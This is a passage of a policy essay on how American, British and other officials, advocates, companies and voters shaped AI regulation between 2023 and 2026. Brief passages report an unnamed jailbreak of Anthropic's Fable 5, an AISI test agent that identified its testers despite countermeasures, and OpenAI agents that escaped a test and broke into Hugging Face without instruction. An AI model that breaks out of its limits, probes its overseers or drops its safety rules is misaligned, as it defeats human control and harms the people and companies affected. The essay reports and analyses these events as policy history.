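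He also told the defence, Treasury, homeland security and commerce departments to develop a classified method for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The results will help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, who objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review and that Trump had not explained what would happen if testers found a threat.

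Trump had therefore partly returned to the policy he had cancelled in January 2025. Under his order, unlike Biden's, participation was voluntary and the tests covered only cyberattack. This is roughly what one would expect if officials respond to capabilities, since Mythos had shown them a danger from hacking.

Only ten days later the administration took much stronger action. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public with safeguards intended to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that on 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent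 him to Bessent, and he told Bessent about it the same day.

On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Lutnick arrived just after 5 p.m. Anthropic needed government approval to let anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. American export law treats giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the ban extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not effectively check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everybody.

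Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the American government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Its binding requirements went further than those of Biden's order, which had demanded only reports. Axios described it as, in effect, a licensing regime. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had said in writing that he was not creating one. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, thought the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the export laws with publicly available AI systems in mind. Talks in Washington stalled, but by 18 June the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were. Anthropic later restored access.

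The timing again fits this view, since the government acted within about a day of hearing about a specific weakness. The choice of target fits less well, because Lutnick restricted only Anthropic. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies, and Anthropic maintained that people could get the same results from other available models. Officials could reasonably answer that a broken safeguard matters more on a stronger model. But they also distrusted the company. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 Mythos users that the government had approved. One of those added was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence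 service, had been pressing for emergency export controls since before Fable's release. Officials were alarmed because of what the models could do, but they probably moved so abruptly, and against only one company, because of their bad relations with Anthropic.

### Taking the company's word

Bessent called the banks to an emergency meeting because of what Anthropic said its model, Mythos, could do. The company had an interest in the claim, since calling a model too dangerous to sell freely also makes it sound impressive. Few outsiders could check. In the second half of April, even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which leads the defence of American civilian networks, had no access to Mythos. Some agencies did get access, and the NSA was soon using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, but the meeting had already taken place by then.

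In Britain, ministers had independent evidence within about a week, from tests of Mythos by the country's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. AISI reported "continued improvement" in capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately weakened systems to find a hidden piece of text, and "significant improvement" in simulated attacks that take many steps. It had been testing frontier models since November 2023, so it could compare Mythos with its predecessors. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model did better with more computing power, which suggested that further gains were likely.

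The testers also stressed that they had worked under controlled conditions and had given the model explicit instructions and access to the systems. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence of what an attacker could do with Mythos than of what it would do without being told to.

On 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned British business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming able to do work that had "previously required rare expertise". They asked company boards to take charge of cybersecurity themselves. The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the government cited the institute's finding that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, faster than it had thought. This is the view's best evidence outside America, because a state body found that an ability was growing and ministers warned the people most exposed to it.

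The institute's independence is limited, however, because it depends on companies to offer it models to test. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British testers, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The same dependence on companies appeared in the United States on 2 December, when the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the agency and other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Outsiders could not judge the warning without knowing what the discoveries were.

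Nearly all this alarm was about cyberattack, which was also Kendall and Jarvis's subject. A large enough attack would count as a catastrophe, but a hacker using an obedient model is a different problem from loss of control, and officials had learned mainly about the first from Mythos. The British testers were also studying loss of control. On 20 April they published an experiment in which they placed an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, in a closed test environment. Despite their first countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators.

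### After the agents got out

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. The incident was more directly relevant to the risk of losing control of AI than anything Mythos had done in April, so it is a good test of whether officials respond to that risk too.

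Barnett's essay includes a 2022 prediction by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, that the public would forget such events within days, as it forgets oil spills. Hobbhahn imagined a series of accidents, including a model that tries to escape from its data centre and another that hacks a large computing cluster. The essay also includes an objection from Stefan Schubert, another writer on AI risk. He argued that people understand oil spills, so one spill does not make them expect many more, but that an accident with a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten them.

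Schubert was closer to the truth about attention. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the incident meant for Britain's safety arrangements and whether companies had to report such events. She also asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were enough or were considering new legal requirements. She was asking weeks after the attack, which suggests that the government had not yet answered these questions in public.

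In the United States, two senators from different parties later asked the White House to go further, with a comprehensive policy on AI safety and cyber threats, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They addressed the request to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who by then also chaired a White House task force on "super intelligence". Trump seemed unmoved. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and the accord he signed with technology companies that month was voluntary.

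The contrast with June counts against the view. A jailbreak that somebody might use in an attack led to export controls within a day or so, while an actual attack by agents acting outside their limits led to questions, letters and a promise that companies would supervise themselves. One reason may be that powerful officials with legal powers and banks to protect were already responsible for cyberattacks, but no comparable officials were responsible for escaping agents. In Kingdon's terms, the problem of escaping agents arrived before a solution was ready to attach to it.

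### Burnham's tipping point

Andy Burnham became British prime minister in July 2026 and at first spoke of AI mostly as a way to improve public services. He set up a taskforce to "unlock growth and prosperity", according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. In September, when the leader of the Liberal Democrats asked him in Parliament about the risks of AI, he agreed that it threatened national security but said it could also make people safer.

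He sounded very different on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. His main reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. People might then not understand the new systems or be sure of controlling them. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the principle he wanted every country to accept, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems."

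Burnham attributed much of this to a four-page letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, which he had asked them to publish (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports the passage he read out. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They thought self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, because companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

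Burnham also cited a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, to take some services offline the week before. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet identified them. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown of these reports. Some of the rise may come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI.

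Burnham wants to turn the principle into an agreement among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. He hopes its leaders will adopt a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in that city on 27 and 28 November 2027, though he admitted that the world could not wait that long to act. He proposed four guardrails:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in;
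- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

At home, Burnham created and chaired a cabinet committee on AI. The government's recent budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Associated Press puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. But Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent. The bill he promised to pass would tighten the cybersecurity duties of essential services, data centres and IT providers, and his office mentioned no new legal duty to make a frontier model safe before release.

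His change of tone is the best evidence that officials can respond to the danger of losing control of AI as well as to hacking. The government's own experts briefed him and he acted on what they told him, but nobody had shown him an AI system improving itself without human help. De Zoete and Burnikell were extrapolating from a trend, and they admitted how unsure they were. At most, he was responding to what experts thought the systems would soon be able to do, which is closer to Barnett's claim that people think ahead than to the story of Mythos.

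Officials also got some of their information from the industry. On 28 November, the day before the date on the institute's letter, Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should do about it. State testers can measure how well a finished model breaks into a computer, but they must rely largely on the companies to learn how much of the work of building the next model is already done by AI.

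## The view that advocates and companies put the risk on the agenda

Officials in Washington and London learned much of what they knew about advanced AI from people who were building it or had feared it for years. Critics have drawn two accusations from this, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a network of researchers and advisers, paid by a few rich donors, supplied governments with the idea of an AI catastrophe and with staff to act on it. The second is that AI companies stressed distant dangers to win rules that suited them.

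### Fellows on Capitol Hill

Politico investigated the network in London and Washington in September and October 2023. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which summarised the American findings, Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was a grant-making organisation run by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, and a mainstay of the effective altruism movement.

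Several of the fellows had jobs close to the people writing the rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was running Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI, and his three main allies on AI each had a fellow working on it or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing with Altman in May. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of defence, homeland security and state, and for two congressional committees with some authority over AI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government.

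The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, trains these fellows and helps them find posts for a year or two. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* reports that most have a background in AI or biotechnology. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's organisations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, so it has not only staffed the party more inclined to regulate.

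Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the offices that host the fellows to direct their work. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still saw a conflict of interest, because fellows were working on policies in which their funders had a stake.

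Stretton's objection is reasonable, but a fellow's presence in an office does not show that the fellow changed its policy. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists want something close to this, but many Republicans worried about China want it too. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

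The evidence about Biden's executive order is better. Jason Matheny, a prominent figure among effective altruists and a former adviser to Horizon, runs the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that advises the American government. In October 2023 he told colleagues at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. Biden signed the order at the end of that month. Matheny had an interest in praising his own institute's work, and "informed" could describe a large influence or a very small one. But he was speaking privately, and the order's reporting duties covered the same subjects that his circle had long studied, including biological weapons and systems that evade human control.

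### The British version

Politico published Laurie Clarke's London investigation, *How Silicon Valley Doomers Are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, on 14 September 2023, seven weeks before the Bletchley summit. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) put the charge more rudely: "the weirdos have captured Westminster". In this account, fringe groups would have stayed obscure without the respectability bought for them by billionaires such as Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud over his cryptocurrency exchange.

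The order of events in Britain makes it harder to credit the advisers with the whole change. Ian Hogarth shaped what the taskforce did, but Downing Street had spoken of existential threats before it appointed him, so he cannot have caused that change in its language. Advocates may still have reached Sunak earlier and by other routes, including through the company heads he met in May 2023, who had read the same literature.

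The largest sum in this account went to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the letter calling for a pause. Politico's March 2024 article about the group was entitled *The Little-Known AI Group That Got $665 Million*, and the money came in cryptocurrency. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, on all subjects. The advocates therefore had substantial funds, although an endowment pays for many years of work and the lobbying figure covers one.

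The philosopher David Thorstad thinks official interest in the risk has grown beyond what the arguments for it justify. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines a central argument for existential risk, that AI systems with almost any goal would find power useful and would therefore try to take it from people. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies it follows that AI systems would try to take it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that advocates would have to show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the ruin of humanity to get it, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the leading mathematical one shows this.

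If Thorstad is right, officials who feared loss of control in 2023 had weaker reasons than they thought, which makes it more plausible that the idea reached government through money and reputation. But his argument doesn't address much of what concerned them. The Bletchley Declaration expressed particular concern about cyberattacks and biotechnology, and a criminal can misuse a model that has no tendency to seek power.

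### The advocates' own account

Many advocates accept the factual part of the accusation and are proud of it. When Barnett argued in November 2023 that governments would have regulated AI anyway, one reader answered that the new policies "did not 'just happen'" and that people in the AI safety community had put a huge amount of effort into them. Another, Siebe Rozendal, wrote that the movement had made the subject respectable, so that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton could read the arguments and speak openly about their fears. Ulrik Horn noted that the Future of Life Institute and an Oxford research centre on existential risk outranked Chatham House, the long-established British foreign affairs institute, in a survey of think tanks working on AI. Rozendal warned against relying on that ranking, since some obscure institutes had also come near the top.

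Yet JWS, a commenter on Barnett's essay, recalled that many of the people who first worried about AI had almost entirely neglected government. JWS said they treated the danger as a technical problem, distrusted the state, and expected AI to advance too suddenly for politicians to matter. JWS's account also suggests that much of the network was as surprised as anyone when governments took an interest.

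In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) agrees that the movement became influential but argues that it did harm by its own standards, because activists who wanted to slow AI down have only sped it up. OpenAI is an obvious example. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of the company, whose chatbot alarmed politicians, and as Horizon's first funder it also helped to pay for some of the people who advised those politicians afterwards. Its support for both seems to reflect a belief that advanced AI was coming and would matter enormously, more than a plan.

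Kingdon's scheme fits most of this. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 made AI a problem for governments, effective altruists were the policy entrepreneurs who had both proposals and people ready. Their preparation is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. Walter Jones's committee kept an oil spill bill ready for fourteen years, and the Exxon Valdez spill showed that the danger it addressed was real.

### The charge of regulatory capture

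People on both the right and the left make the second accusation. They agree about the companies' motive but disagree about its result. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser when he attacked Anthropic in October 2025, believed that frightening stories lead to heavy rules, which large firms can afford to follow but start-ups cannot. He extended the complaint to the charities, and Fortune (2025) reported his claim that Open Philanthropy's money had done more than warn people about AI. Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

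Critics on the left think that talk of catastrophe leads to too few rules. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI systems, responded to the letter calling for a pause with a joint statement that asked governments to deal with harms already under way. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that fights over existential risk often drew attention away from harms caused by corporate control of AI and from enforcing existing laws. Companies could then look responsible while nobody interfered with their existing business.

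The American record since 2023 fits the left's version better than Sacks's. Congress passed no licensing law, and Biden's order required reports only for models trained with more computing power than GPT-4, so start-ups with small models were exempt. But the order also had sections on workers, consumers, civil rights and privacy, so the talk of catastrophe did not crowd out everything else. Congress had also failed to regulate social media, as Blumenthal complained, when few politicians had heard of existential risk from AI.

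Companies that had called for regulation did not always support specific bills. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. Within fifteen months, according to the AI Now Institute, he had gone from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. By then, in August 2024, California's legislature was passing SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to plan against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that such rules belonged at the federal level. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed SB 53, a narrower Californian law that relied mainly on transparency.

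OpenAI's conduct counts against Sacks's theory, because a company that wanted heavy regulation as a barrier against rivals should have welcomed SB 1047. But it is still consistent with a subtler kind of capture, in which a firm praises regulation in general and resists each particular law. Anthropic's conduct is more consistent with its warnings, but it helped to soften the bill before supporting it, so its conduct can be read either suspiciously or charitably. Critics should at least say in advance which behaviour would count against their view, because if supporting a law and opposing it are both signs of capture, a company cannot show that it is sincere.

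By 2025 a large part of the industry was openly spending money to oppose AI laws. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes Leading the Future, a network built around super PACs, which are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sacks was reportedly backing a separate group that planned to spend at least $100 million on the 2026 congressional elections in support of Trump's AI policies, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump’s AI Agenda* (2026).

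Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million, and some of OpenAI's own staff objected. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, about it at a tense meeting in May 2026. OpenAI then said publicly that it doesn't direct the network or have any view of its operations. Jason Wolfe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the statement but said he disliked much of what he had heard about the group. Evidently a company's president can pay to fight regulation while its researchers want more of it, so it is risky to infer a single corporate motive from what any of them says.

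People inside the industry also called for slower development in 2026, in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Altman, whose company had called for mandatory national rules three days earlier, promised to match it. A general slowdown would reduce the leading firms' sales, so calling for one is a strange way to seek an advantage. But it would also keep those firms in the lead, and competition authorities usually take notice when competitors agree to hold back together.

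If Anthropic was trying to capture the American government, it was not succeeding. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 was the most forceful rule that Washington had yet imposed on a frontier model, and it applied only to Anthropic.

### China, Sweden and Germany

Countries where the network was weaker show what governments might have done without it. One reader of Barnett's essay suggested looking at China, where fear of extinction was less common and less influential. Going by China's example, governments evidently do not need effective altruists to persuade them to regulate AI. In January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the Chinese government published draft rules on deepfakes, and its rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what users see online, took effect that March. The rules on generative AI that followed in 2023 required companies to check their training data and test what their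 models produced.

But the Chinese testing standard concentrated on other kinds of misbehaviour, not on catastrophe. The same reader thought that key provisions of Biden's order, by contrast, clearly showed the influence of people worried about extinction, and that without them Biden would have done something closer to his earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document on issues such as discrimination and privacy. The network probably did not cause governments to regulate AI, but it seems to have considerably influenced which dangers they chose to regulate.

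Chinese experts had the idea that AI might threaten humans before the Western summits, whether they reached it independently or from reading the same books. Another reader quoted a Chinese standards institute that wrote in 2018 that AI systems which might threaten humans must be assessed and regulated, and a Chinese committee that worried in 2019 about algorithms improving themselves. However, Chinese rules have mainly addressed other concerns.

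Sweden had prominent advocates whom its politicians mostly ignored. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched an archive of Swedish newspapers for opinion articles that mentioned AI between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three researchers divided these between them and recorded whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk such as a threat to humanity's existence, or no risk.

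Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, companies 15 and politicians 14. Short-term risk was the subject of 31 articles and long-term risk of 11. Academics wrote eight of those 11, and politicians and computer scientists wrote none. Four were by the only mathematician to write about long-term risk. The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, but most of the additional warnings were about short-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians led the debate, which was unusual for Sweden, where voters in the 1980s and 1990s had taken their opinions on computers and robots from the political parties.

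The sample is small, and some of the paper's counts by type of author do not add up. Opinion pages also do not show whom ministers listen to in private. Still, having a well-known advocate was not enough to make Swedish politicians write about extinction. Max Tegmark, who launched the letter calling for a pause, is Swedish and sometimes appears in the country's media as an expert.

German politicians discussed AI at length well before ChatGPT. Political scientists have analysed what they and others said between November 2017 and November 2019, the year before and the year after Germany's national AI strategy. They coded 1,035 statements from 281 articles in two leading newspapers, 356 speeches in the federal parliament and 818 comments sent to a government consultation. For each statement, they recorded the speaker, the policy problem raised and the kind of remedy proposed. They then measured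 how often speakers linked each problem to each remedy.

Technology, business and education were prominent problem areas in all three places. There was less agreement about remedies, with members of parliament favouring investment and education while newspapers gave more room to regulation and action by companies. The two debates became somewhat more alike in the second year, as regulation became more prominent in both. The researchers sorted problems into 21 broad policy fields with no separate field for catastrophe, so they could have missed some early warnings. But if extinction had been a leading theme, business and education would have been unlikely to rank highest.

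Germany nevertheless signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included wording about catastrophe, at a summit Britain organised in November 2023. In the same month it argued that makers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves, a position that still resembled the older German debate about investment and industry. Advocates and companies who persuaded one host government could therefore put wording about catastrophe before 28 governments, but each government still decided its own position on binding law.

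## The view that officials are following voters

On this view, officials talk about the dangers of AI because voters dislike it, often for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe, and may not need experts, campaigners or companies to persuade them. In 2026 candidates from both American parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and the safety of children who use chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, became the main target. Brookings, a Washington think tank, called them "a convenient proxy" for bigger arguments about the country's future. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, thought people were angry because the world seemed to be "spinning faster and less and less in their control", as Mills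 (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

If officials are following voters, public concern should rise before official concern does, and officials should deal with the things voters complain about.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls since 2023 have repeatedly found that most Americans are uneasy about AI. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, commissioned the earliest poll in the table below, which is reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The result on jobs comes from Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). The two Fox News polls are reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). The Pew Research Center also asked about the pace of AI, in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).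 So did AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute, and its results appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Date | Pollster and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, 1,001 voters | Slow down or speed up the development of AI? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
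| August 2025 | Reuters/Ipsos, 4,446 adults | Concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently"? | 71% concerned |
| 12–15 December 2025 | Fox News, 1,001 registered voters | How worried are you about AI? | 63% extremely or very worried, up 7 points in two years |
| 17–23 February 2026 | Pew, adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
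| May 2026 | Fox News, registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC, adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The Pew and AP-NORC results look almost identical, but Pew's include people who were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers account for almost everyone polled. Of the people who gave Pew an opinion, 75 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly. The two polls therefore give no sign that alarm about the pace of AI grew between February and September 2026, although Anthropic announced Mythos and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in those months.

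Opinion about data centres seems to have moved much further. In September 2025, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten opposed having one in their community, as Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports. The polls asked different questions, but the change is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

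Americans worry about losing control of AI when pollsters raise the subject, but they mention such fears less often when they answer in their own words. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an academic survey of 1,000 adults that August, in which 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. The survey may understate wider fears, because people asked about a local building are likely to give local reasons.

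Voters also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most were worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop AI development completely. A politician could cite this poll to support almost any policy short of a ban.

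### Worry and votes

A voter can be very worried about AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons. Before the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, hardly anyone named AI as the most important issue. In an October poll by the New York Times and Siena, less than 1 per cent did, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). In an NBC poll the same month, 3 per cent named AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In a Gallup poll, AI and data centres ranked tenth of eleven issues, ahead only of climate change.

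NBC's exit poll found that 23 per cent of voters considered data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent considered them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. These results are compatible with the earlier, seemingly opposite ones, because voters could call several issues crucial or major but could name only one as the most important. The combined 56 per cent is also modest compared with the roughly nine in ten who called corruption a major factor and the similar share who said the same of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). When Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI came last at 1 per cent.

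The exit poll is also weak evidence about whether voters fear catastrophe. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and Reason, the question was about AI data centres, while the Cato Institute says it was about AI and data centres. With either wording, a voter angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer as one who feared extinction.

Similar results from different broadcasters also should not count as independent confirmation. The polling firm SSRS questioned tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026), so the broadcasters' figures probably come from the same interviews. Edwards-Levy (2025), in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*, advised readers to treat exit polls as estimates, especially before pollsters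 have adjusted them to the final results.

Even a perfectly accurate exit poll would be weak evidence of why people voted as they did, because it records only the reasons they give. Trump's approval rating among voters was 38 per cent, and someone who had already decided to vote against his party could sincerely list data centres among their grievances.

Local ballots give clearer evidence, since voters were deciding only on data centres. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 such contests. Voters approved 27 measures restricting or objecting to data centres, though 21 of the restrictions were in Ohio, by the Cato Institute's count.

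An effect on the contest between the parties is harder to find. In the academics' August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democratic candidates, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason magazine suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with less to attack. Newsweek rated 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans as AI "boosters". However, Republicans in Congress were on average much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so Republican losses for other reasons would probably have produced a similar count.

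Politicians behaved as if the issue mattered. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres between January and early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new data centres, but he still lost his seat. Trump, however, kept defending data centres, although 67 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI.

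### What the new majorities propose

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Many of their proposals concern frontier AI rather than electricity bills. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the main ideas in circulation:

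- federal safety standards for AI systems;
- continuous independent evaluation of frontier models;
- compulsory reporting of incidents;
- transparency rules for high-risk models;
- a "kill switch" that would let certain companies stop their systems after a breach.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, would go further and permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her version would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. WilmerHale also expects bills that address voters' complaints more directly, including those about chatbots and children, lost jobs and the energy costs of data centres.

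Democrats have not agreed on how to proceed. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own powers. Members of Congress also disagree about whether federal rules should override state laws. Trahan would override only the weaker state laws. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to help Congress respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

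Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and it would need 67 there and 290 in the House to override a veto. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate but could not, at present, survive a veto. He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voters' backlash. But he thinks the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did most to build support in Congress. This is Wiblin's judgement, and he wants much stricter rules, but it fits the proposals. Voters gave Congress a reason to act on AI, but much of the content of the proposals came from incidents and experts.

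### How a new issue becomes partisan

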